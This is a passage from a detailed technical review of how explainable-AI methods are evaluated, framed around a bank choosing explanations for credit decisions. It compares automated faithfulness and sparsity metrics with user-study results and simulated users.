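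Software suites implement a small part of this. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) counts more than 30 metrics in Quantus, one of the most comprehensive toolkits. *OpenXAI* (2022), which is for tabular data, has eleven metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness, and six attribution methods, four of which need gradients. Decision trees have no gradients, so if the bank's model consists of them, only LIME and SHAP remain. M4 computes five faithfulness metrics for six methods. *XAI-Units* (2025) adopts unit tests from software engineering, which are small checks with known right answers.

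Two larger benchmarks also test the metrics themselves. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) ran 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and point clouds. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 methods and 17 metrics on models that read forms, receipts and other documents. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) is closer to the bank's problem. It benchmarks attribution methods on synthetic tables and public datasets that include credit records, and finds that no method is best in every setting.

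### How far the metrics disagree

Even metrics of the same property can rank methods differently. Li and colleagues scored three methods on one image classifier. Integrated gradients had the best MoRF score, at 0.709, and GradCAM had the worst of the three, at 0.628. On ABPC, which uses the same deletion curve, GradCAM scored best, at 0.424 against 0.377 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, had the best infidelity score. Random maps scored 0.599 on MoRF, nearly as much as GradCAM, but only 0.008 on ABPC, so MoRF alone was a poor guide, at least on this model.

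Across all their models and methods, the correlations between pairs of metrics ranged from −0.17 to 0.59, with infidelity's sign reversed so that higher is always better. The three highest, from 0.44 to 0.59, were among ABPC, infidelity and a score for how closely an explanation matches the average explanation from several models. Li and colleagues regard these three as potential alternatives to one another, while MoRF and the painted-patch test assess faithfulness in different ways.

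Klein and colleagues found wider gaps. On images, their eleven faithfulness metrics ranked occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the effect, anywhere from second to 16th of 17. For occlusion and three other methods, the metrics' ranks varied less than random ranks in only about 27% of the cases tested. The metrics agreed far more on three versions of SHAP, one of which they mostly placed near the bottom. Agreement about weak methods is useful for a shortlist, even when the metrics disagree about which method is best.

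Some of the disagreement comes from metrics that don't work. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and counted how often each metric gave the intact version the better score. Guessing would be right half the time. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces random groups of features and correlates the change in output with the group's total attribution, was right 98% of the time. The R² score was right 97% of the time, and a robustness metric 96%.

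Infidelity handled added noise well. But when Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve, which kept the effect sizes but attached them to the wrong feature values, it was right only 35% of the time. Two measures of concentration, complexity and sparseness, were right 32% and 35% of the time on average across all kinds of damage. Noise tends to inflate a few attributions, which improves both scores. The test may favour the R² score, which is built from curves, because the damage was to curves. Even so, a faithfulness metric should rank an intact explanation above a shuffled one.

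Saifullah and colleagues also had trouble with the infidelity metric, which gave almost every method nearly the same score. Their monotonicity metric, a yes-or-no check that the output moves steadily as features change, usually returned no because a little noise is enough to break the pattern. Five of their other faithfulness metrics agreed strongly, and occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. Many differences in rank were not statistically significant.

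That agreement is probably inflated, because the metrics replaced missing features with the same values that the explanation methods had used, and occlusion itself works by replacing features. A method can do well on a metric partly because the two carry out almost the same calculation. Li and colleagues noticed a similar overlap between LIME and their deletion metrics.

### How the settings change a ranking

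*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes removing a feature by setting it to zero or some other baseline, by drawing a plausible value given the remaining features, or by retraining the model without it. The choice can reverse which explanation scores higher, even when the model and the explanations stay the same. Suppose the risk score rises by 0.02 for each £1,000 less income and by 0.01 for each percentage point of credit used. The applicant earns £30,000 and uses 60% of her credit. If the baseline is an average applicant with £50,000 and 50%, income accounts for 0.40 of the difference in risk score and credit use for 0.10. An explanation that lists income first then gets a MoRF score of 0.30, and one that lists credit use first gets 0.20. If the baseline is a barely approved applicant with £33,000 and 30%, income accounts for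 0.06 and credit use for 0.30, and the scores become 0.14 and 0.22.

Saifullah and colleagues chose their baselines with a separate test. They replaced random sets of features, from 10% to 80% of the input, with each candidate value and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Every replacement removes information, so they attributed any extra loss of accuracy to the input being unusual and kept the value that reduced accuracy least. The bank could do the same with its own records. This makes the scores less erratic, but the bank would still have to decide which comparison an applicant needs.

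The type of perturbation matters too. When Gomez and colleagues scored five methods on photographs of birds, Grad-CAM++ came first if they blacked out regions, and Score-CAM came first if they unblurred them. Other settings had little effect. Saifullah and colleagues got very similar rankings from faithfulness correlation whether they replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the features.

Rescaling explanations can change the gap between two methods' scores without changing their ranking. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed one fitted multiplier per feature, LIME's R² rose from 0.54 to 0.76, while SHAP's rose only from 0.80 to 0.82. LIME had captured much of the pattern but understated its size. That error may matter little to a bank that will list reasons without numbers.

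Rankings also transfer poorly between kinds of data. Klein and colleagues found that they usually stayed similar across datasets and models of the same kind, but LIME's faithfulness rank averaged about 15th of 17 on images and 5th of 14 on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. Image benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for how methods will rank on a credit model with thirty inputs.

### Three ways to use several scores

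A team using several metrics has to combine them into one decision. It can set a minimum for some or all of the metrics and drop any method that falls short. It can standardise the scores and add them up, with weights if some metrics matter more. Or it can drop a method only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one.

The table gives a real example, using four of the five metrics that Gomez and colleagues computed on the bird photographs. It omits the fifth, on which all five methods scored slightly below zero. Calibration is the correlation between a region's saliency and the drop in the model's score when that region is masked. To meet the minimums, a method must score at most 0.025 on deletion and at least 0.25 on insertion. The total adds the four scores with equal weight, after converting each to standard deviations from the five methods' average and reversing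 the sign for deletion.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion | Calibration | Sparsity | Meets minimums | Total | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 8.54 | yes | 2.76 | yes |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 5.28 | no | −4.17 | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 6.73 | no | 0.97 | yes |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 6.63 | no | 0.10 | yes |
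| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 5.96 | yes | 0.35 | yes |

If the user study can test two methods, the shortlist is Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM under the minimums, or Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM++ under the total. The third rule leaves four methods, removing only Grad-CAM, which scores worse than Ablation-CAM on every metric.

Minimum scores suit properties that a method must have. But someone has to choose the numbers, and there is little published guidance on how to do so. For example, lowering the insertion minimum from 0.25 to 0.20 would let in Grad-CAM++, which scores best on deletion.

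Adding up each method's scores always produces a full ranking, so it can fill exactly as many places as the study has. Li and colleagues add five standardised scores with equal weight. But a strong score can hide a poor one, and the weights are hard to defend. Doubling the weight on calibration would replace Grad-CAM++ with RISE. Adding the raw scores would do the same, because sparsity runs from 5 to 9 while the other scores are all below 1, and Grad-CAM++ leads RISE on sparsity by only 0.10. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals for weighted sums and harmonic means but no consensus on how to combine metrics.

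Klein and colleagues object that averages hide disagreement between metrics. They rank the methods on each metric separately, then report the spread of each method's ranks alongside the average. A method ranked eighth on every metric has the same average rank as one ranked first on half the metrics and 15th on the other half, but only the second method might be the best candidate.

Keeping all unbeaten methods does not itself require weights or minimums, and it removes the fewest candidates. It may remove very few, especially with many metrics, because each added metric is another on which a weak method could score best. A method whose explanations are perfectly stable but uninformative would be kept for its robustness score alone, so a faithfulness minimum needs to be applied first.

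The rule also ignores the size of a difference. If the table had only deletion and insertion, the rule would drop Ablation-CAM, which has the best total score, because Score-CAM beats it by 0.0207 to 0.0215 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.27 to 0.26 on insertion. Differences that small could easily be noise. A team can guard against this by dropping a method only when another beats it by more than the scores vary between samples of the test data.

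## How well automated scores predict human results

The results of the ten-candidate model depend on r, the correlation between a method's benchmark score and its usefulness to people. To measure r, researchers must score several explanation methods automatically and test the same methods on people. Few studies have done both, and most of those used image classifiers. The correlations they report are generally low, often below 0.3, the value the model used for a weak proxy.

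Some of these studies checked whether higher-scoring explanations from a single method helped people more, and did not measure r itself. Their results can differ from those of comparisons between whole methods. For example, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring map may help people no more than its lowest-scoring one, while Grad-CAM as a whole still helps more than a lower-scoring method.

### Saliency maps

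Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to check an image classifier's answers. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw heat maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another group saw heat maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

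About half of the participants worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and the rest on dog breeds. The classifier misclassified two-thirds of the images, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it. On ImageNet, participants were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 76.1% with similar images. On dog breeds, none of the explanations improved on the baseline of 61.7%. Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy to 56.7%, and similar images to 57.2%.

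Nguyen and colleagues then scored the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps with three localisation metrics, which compare a map with a box that annotators drew around the object. The metrics were intersection over union (IoU), a pass/fail version of IoU with a threshold of 0.5, and the pointing game, which checks whether the map's strongest point lies inside the box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these scores and participants' accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

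These correlations are across images within one method, so they don't show whether a method with better average overlap would help people more. A localisation metric also can't score explanations that show similar images, because they have no heat map. A shortlist based on these metrics would have left them out, although they were the most helpful explanation on ImageNet. This could happen often, because *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on saliency maps, finds that other kinds of explanation usually did better than saliency maps.

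*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods by testing whether people could use saliency maps to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most conditions, the maps. They then predicted the outputs for seven new images. These came without maps, which could have revealed the answers, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

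Of 1,150 people recruited, about 240 per task passed the quality checks, or roughly 30 per condition. In one task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, averaged over the three tests.

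| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the husky and wolf task from about 62% to 82%. Only SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant gain on both that task and the leaf task, and no method gave one on the fox task.

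Colin and colleagues compared these results with a deletion-based faithfulness score. The correlation was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the methods that scored highest on faithfulness were among the least useful. But with six methods per task, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so deletion could still be a moderately good proxy for usefulness.

The human results also varied by task. Across the six methods, the husky column has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the leaf column and −0.8 with the fox column, although the differences between methods on foxes could be due to chance. A benchmark that ranks methods the same way for every task could not have predicted all three columns.

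In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, task performance and seven metrics for Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each used maps from one method. In each of 12 rounds, they studied three photographs from one class alongside the saliency maps for those photographs. They then estimated the percentage of that class the classifier labelled correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs.

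The estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. A shortlist of the top two methods on a single metric would have included Grad-CAM for five of the seven metrics, hardly more often than picking two of the three methods at random. Grad-CAM may also have benefited from how it was displayed, because participants saw its colours on top of the photograph, which was faint behind LIME's maps and missing behind those of guided backpropagation.

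Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether participants made better estimates in rounds with better-scoring maps. Of 21 combinations of method and metric, 12 showed a significant relationship, but in 7 of those, better scores went with worse estimates. Only deletion and a localisation metric had no significant results in the wrong direction.

Two of the seven wrong-way results concern sparseness, and Kares and colleagues may have read that score backwards. They treat a low value as more concise, but in the Quantus toolkit they used, sparseness is a Gini index, which rises as a map becomes more concentrated. Their other measure of conciseness ranks the three methods in the opposite order from their reading of sparseness. The results are also less certain than the analysis suggests, because it treats about 55 people's answers to the same 12 sets of maps as if they concerned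 hundreds of different sets.

### Tabular data and text

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested explanations in a setting much closer to the bank's. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets, two of them about credit. Participants decided whether each case was risky, either with no explanation or with a bar chart and short written reasons based on one of eight versions of SHAP. The versions differed in what they substituted for a missing feature, such as zero, the average value, or values from similar records.

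None of the eight explanation versions made participants more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Differences between the versions on metrics such as deletion, insertion and sparsity did little to predict which explanations people found clear or how confident they felt. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the metrics are decoupled from how useful explanations are for making decisions. However, there was no gain in accuracy for the metrics to predict.

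The most direct evidence for counterfactual explanations comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for predictions about edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings on five questions, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into a quality score and compared it with seven metrics.

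Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.31. The trust score is high when the changed record lies much closer to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations, including those for sparsity and proximity, were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations varied widely between datasets, which the overall figures don't show. On the mushroom dataset, four metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. On the obesity dataset, three had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other, had a negative correlation on the mushroom dataset and a positive one on the obesity dataset. On the heart disease dataset, no correlations were significant.

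Liedeker and colleagues take this to mean that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, the direction is uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't report reversing it for the analysis. If they didn't, the preferences were the opposite, and counterfactuals with a higher trust score got worse ratings. In either case, the association between diversity and ratings has opposite signs in the two datasets.

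Combining metrics did not help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in five kinds of predictive model, and on average every kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. In the one case they describe in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation in ratings it had not been fitted to. Larger combinations did worse. The 33% is probably too high, since it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

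All 85 counterfactuals came from the same generation method, so the study ranks explanations rather than methods. It could also reliably detect only large correlations. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Pooling all 85 gives the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3, but it mixes datasets in which the same metric's correlation has opposite signs. The study would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.3 on a single dataset, although a metric that predictive would be useful for shortlisting.

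The most encouraging correlations come from text. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) examined ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard. Each system gives an answer and picks out the sentences that support it, and the leaderboard scores both by their overlap with human annotations. The study added five artificial systems, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five people, five per system, then rated the results.

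Most of the correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5, which Schuff and colleagues call weak. But they used Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in the same order. A τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, the same share that a proxy with r = 0.7 orders correctly in the ten-candidate model. The artificial systems probably raised the agreement, since both people and metrics can easily distinguish random sentences from relevant ones.

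Schuff and colleagues also found that the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings fell over time, from moderate to weak or even negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The evidence for a decline is thin, because they had only ten real systems and looked at 12 months of submissions at a time. But the same could happen to any metric that developers use to tune explanation methods.

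### An experiment that controlled faithfulness

Real methods that differ in faithfulness usually also differ in how their explanations look, how much they highlight and how noisy they are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by constructing the explanations themselves. They generated wavy lines and added a small peak or valley to each at a random place. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and lines with an added valley in class B. The lines also had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so a person could not easily tell which one mattered without help.

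That help was a heat map over the line. In one condition, it covered exactly the stretch with the added peak or valley. In the others, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps at only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's class for 20 lines and saw the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. They could see the heat maps during the test, unlike participants in the study by Colin and colleagues.

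| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Mean accuracy in the test | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. People were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, so faithfulness mattered in this task. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points between 70% and 55% correctness, and the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which Baer and colleagues had set as the smallest fall that would matter. They interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference.

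A simpler reading is that accuracy could hardly fall further, because at 70% correctness participants were only 4.4 points above guessing. The two drops before that were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which would also fit a steady decline that stops when people start guessing. An easier task, in which people did well even with a poor heat map, might show accuracy falling below 70% correctness too.

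The results were inconclusive for the step from 100% to 85%, which matters most for comparing good methods. Baer and colleagues think that real methods could plausibly differ by this much. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true effect could be large or zero. A bank choosing between two fairly faithful methods can't tell from this experiment whether the better one would help people more.

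Of the 51 participants shown perfect heat maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, and most of the others did little better than chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score.

The task probably explains some of the failures. The heat map only showed participants where to look, so they still had to notice that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the line underneath. Others may not have tried very hard, which is difficult to check online. Even among the 23 high scorers with perfect heat maps, only 12 could name the rule. Baer and colleagues could not determine why other participants with perfect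 heat maps stayed near chance.

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results can't show whether a poor heat map is worse than none. The experiment also used a simple artificial task, and its percentages measure overlap with a known answer, so a bank can't convert them into a pass mark for deletion or infidelity.

### Why scores and human results come apart

A low correlation between a metric and a human result can have at least five causes. They need different remedies, and most of the studies can't fully separate them.

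Sometimes a metric does not measure what it is supposed to. Saifullah and colleagues found that infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with their other faithfulness metrics, although all of them are meant to measure the same property. Localisation metrics can give a faithful map a poor score. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow, but the annotators drew their box around the wolf. Guided backpropagation had the best deletion score in the study by Kares and colleagues, even though its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the correctness of the explanations themselves.

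A faithful explanation can also lack the information a task requires. Colin and colleagues think this is why no method helped with the foxes. A saliency map can show that the ears matter, but not whether the classifier is responding to pointed ears or round ones. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when these regions were more similar, and for the foxes they were very similar with every method. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on three tasks, but it fits the results on dog breeds, where heat maps often highlighted a broad area of the body without showing which feature distinguished the breed. If it is right, raising the faithfulness score would not have made the maps more useful.

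In an experiment reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 50 people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some explanations contain the right information, but people can't use it, and faithfulness metrics are not designed to detect this problem. The clearest evidence comes from the participants who saw perfect heat maps in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. Everything they needed to predict the AI's class was on the screen, yet some did so almost without error while others guessed. Visual clutter may be another obstacle. Colin and colleagues estimated a map's complexity by how well its image file compresses. The simplest maps were the most useful for images of huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues dropped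 SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy for participants to use.

In other studies, people could do the task without the explanation. For example, most adults can tell whether a photograph shows a cauldron. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants often judged a label correctly even when the heat map barely overlapped the object. On ImageNet, participants were 72.1% accurate with heat maps made without the classifier and 72.6% accurate with Grad-CAM. If a map made without the classifier helps people as much as one based on it, their accuracy is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

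In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed 62 people photographs of faces in which only the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest were visible, increasing from 5% to 60% of the image. Participants said whether each face looked happy or angry. They did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients, and this order was stable. When the neural network classified the same masked faces, the methods had no consistent order.

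Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automated metrics don't represent what matters to people. But their participants had to identify facial expressions, not work out what the network was doing. Guided backpropagation tends to pick out edges, and a face drawn in edges is easy to recognise. The human ranking may therefore show which methods select the pixels that make a face easiest to recognise.

Finally, the explanations may be too similar to rank. On the leaf task, five of the six methods had average accuracies within 2.5 percentage points of each other. With about 30 people per method and 21 answers each, chance alone would move each average by about 1.5 points, even if all participants were equally able. It would be hard for any metric to predict an order that could change if the study were repeated. The eight SHAP versions probably have the same problem, and so would 108 versions of LIME.

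Noise in the human results also makes a good metric look worse than it is. In standard measurement theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in human averages that reflects real differences between explanations. If half of the variation is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35. Liedeker and colleagues describe the reliability of their averaged ratings as modest, and those averages varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale. Their near-zero correlations can't all come from noise, since multiplying by a number below 1 does not turn a strong correlation into none. But some of the true correlations are probably larger than the published ones.

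The bank cannot simply adopt a value of r from any of these studies, because no one has measured the correlation across a varied set of methods for loan officers or applicants. Anything from zero to 0.3 would be a reasonable guess for a standard metric, and the results of Colin and colleagues suggest that it could even be negative. At r = 0, the four top-scoring methods out of ten are on average no better or worse than four picked at random, and choosing among them with a user study still gives an expected usefulness of 1.03. At r = −0.3, this falls to 0.73. Choosing the top scorer without a user study would give an average of 0 at r = 0 and −0.46 at r = −0.3.

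### When the metric is right and people are wrong

Several of the studies compared metrics with people's opinions of the explanations. This is a poor test of faithfulness metrics, because people can like an unfaithful explanation. Schuff and colleagues imagine an explanation that convinces readers and correctly describes how a system reached its answer. They then replace the system with one that reaches the same answer in a different way, but keep the explanation. Readers would be just as convinced, since nothing they can see has changed, but the explanation is now false. A good faithfulness metric would give it a lower score, while people's ratings would stay the same.

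In the experiments, people did miss errors like this when they gave their opinions. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 59% of participants who saw perfect heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those who saw heat maps that were only 55% correct, although that group did barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heat maps were perfect, and mostly hardly at all otherwise. In the experiment with two concepts, people were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The fraud analysts became more confident without becoming more accurate.

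Adebayo and colleagues warn that judging saliency maps by eye can mislead for the same reason. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines that look like a plausible account of what a network detects. A metric that ranked it last would have contradicted the participants who found it most helpful for reading faces, but the ranking would have correctly reflected how poorly the method explains the network.

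The law requires the bank's letters to give the factors it actually considered. If the bank chose its explanation method by applicants' ratings, it could send them reasons that they like but that are false.

This defence applies to faithfulness metrics but much less to the others. Developers value sparsity and proximity largely because they expect people to prefer short explanations and small changes. If people's ratings don't follow those scores, that is direct evidence against using the scores as a proxy for what people want.

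The defence is also weaker when the human result measures how well people perform a task. Someone trying to predict a model's output should benefit from an accurate account of the model, so the low correlation that Colin and colleagues found can't be explained by participants liking the wrong maps. It could still result from comparing too few methods, or from maps that show where to look but not what to look for. Both problems were smaller in Baer and colleagues' experiment, where large losses of faithfulness did make people worse at predicting the AI.

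## Simulated users trained on the study task

Deletion, sparsity and similar metrics give an explanation the same score whether a loan officer will use it to predict the model's decisions or an applicant will use it to plan a better application. A simulated user takes a participant's place and does the study task with the explanation, so its score depends on the task. Some simulated users are language models instructed to act like participants, but this section covers much smaller programs, most of which learn the task from examples.

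### How to build a simulated user

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general procedure called SimEvals. Suppose the bank is planning a forward simulation study, in which loan officers see an application with an explanation and predict whether the model approved it.

The bank's software first builds a set of observations, each containing what a participant would see. If an application has ten features and the explanation is from LIME, an observation is a list of the ten feature values and their ten weights. The software then labels each observation with the right answer to the study question. In forward simulation, the right answer is the model's output.

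Next, the software trains a machine-learning model, called the agent, to predict the labels. This step corresponds to the practice round of a user study, in which participants answer questions and get feedback. Finally, the software tests the agent on new observations. The bank trains one agent for each explanation method and another on the applications alone, then compares their test accuracy.

The labels depend on the study task. If participants judge whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, the label is whether the model's output goes up when income is increased. Some questions concern the whole model, such as whether its training data contained a particular error. For these, each observation must include explanations of many cases, and the software has to train many models, some on data with the error and some on data without it, because a single model would give every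 observation the same label.

Chen and colleagues used a small neural network as the agent, with up to 1,000 training observations and 250 for testing. An ordinary computer is enough to train and test such an agent on tabular data, so the bank could also use agents to compare settings, such as how many features to list or whether to show the model's output next to the explanation.

### Three comparisons with people

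Chen and colleagues compared their agents with people on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest amount of data the agents received. The Anchors method gives a rule under which the model's output almost always stays the same. A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up one curve per feature, so the curves themselves serve as the explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
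|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Counterfactual question | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Finding a data bug | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |

For the last two tasks, they ran their own studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 20 participants per arm. Each participant answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

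The counterfactual question was whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its price. Participants saw the item's height, length and price. In three of the four arms, they also saw an importance score for each measurement. The price came from an artificial formula that differed from item to item, so participants could not memorise the answer.

LIME's score gives the answer because it is the slope of a line fitted close to the item. SHAP's score instead compares the item with an average one. Suppose lengths run from 7 to 17, and the price peaks at 12 and falls by the square of the distance from 12. For an item of length 13, a little more length lowers the price by about 2 per unit, so LIME gives length a negative weight. But a length of 13 still brings a higher price than most lengths, so SHAP gives it a score of about +7.

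People did significantly better with LIME than in any other arm, and the other three arms did not differ significantly from one another. The agent ranked those three in exactly the reverse of the human order, so the small differences between its scores did not predict how people would rank. Chen and colleagues warn against interpreting small gaps between agents. They had also expected LIME to do best before running anything, because earlier work had explained why SHAP doesn't answer this question. The agent's results therefore confirmed an argument that a careful researcher could have made without them.

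In the data-bug task, participants judged whether a model that predicts incomes had learned from faulty data, in which the average age had replaced many high earners' real ages. SHAP and GAM helped participants significantly more than LIME or the model's predictions alone. The agents also helped with designing the study. When an agent had SHAP explanations of the model's predictions for ten people, it found the bug 84% of the time, and with explanations for 100 people it found the bug 99.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore gave participants charts that each combined 1,000 explanations. If they had shown only ten, a poor result might have reflected the number of examples more than the method.

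The forward simulation comparison is weaker than it looks. Its human results come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, using income records and film reviews. Some students took part twice, which gave 39 tests, or about four for each combination of method and dataset. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited case, before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

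On income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from a baseline of 70.7% (p = 0.014). The only other significant gain was 9.5 points on counterfactual questions, from a method that shows a similar known case. With twenty overlapping comparisons, about one would be significant by chance, so neither result is secure. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. In general, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students' ratings of an explanation predicted whether they would answer correctly.

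Chen and colleagues present the income results as human accuracy on forward simulation, but those figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal report separate forward-test results only for income records and film reviews pooled, where LIME's gain of 5.7 points was not significant (p = 0.197).

The agent also had an easier task than the students. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal gave the students no explanations of the cases they were predicting, because some explanations reveal the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes its own estimate of the model's output. The agent received that display for every test case, so its perfect score is unsurprising. When the agent received only LIME's weights, it scored 86.3% after 16 training examples, compared with 89.2% for Anchors, and LIME overtook Anchors only at 1,000 examples. LIME's lead over Anchors at small sample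 sizes therefore came from the extra items in its display.

### Simulating properties instead of methods

A comparison of LIME with SHAP does not directly show which method to use on another task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore compare explanations that differ in known properties. Their procedure, XAIsim2real, searches for feature attributions that solve

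minimise faithfulness loss, subject to property loss = 0.

The property could be sparsity, robustness or both. If no property is required, the result is the most faithful explanation. In the experiments, sparse explanations had only two non-zero attributions, and robust ones gave every case the same attributions. The methods for finding these explanations were approximate and relied on knowing the AI's formula. Nofshin and colleagues wrote the formulas themselves and chose ones for which no explanation could have every property at once.

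The simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels of yes-or-no questions, because the researchers assumed that people would struggle to learn deeper logic in one session. It learned from ten examples and saw numbers rounded to one significant figure. A second version, with limited attention, used only the two largest attributions when it multiplied features by their attributions and added up the results.

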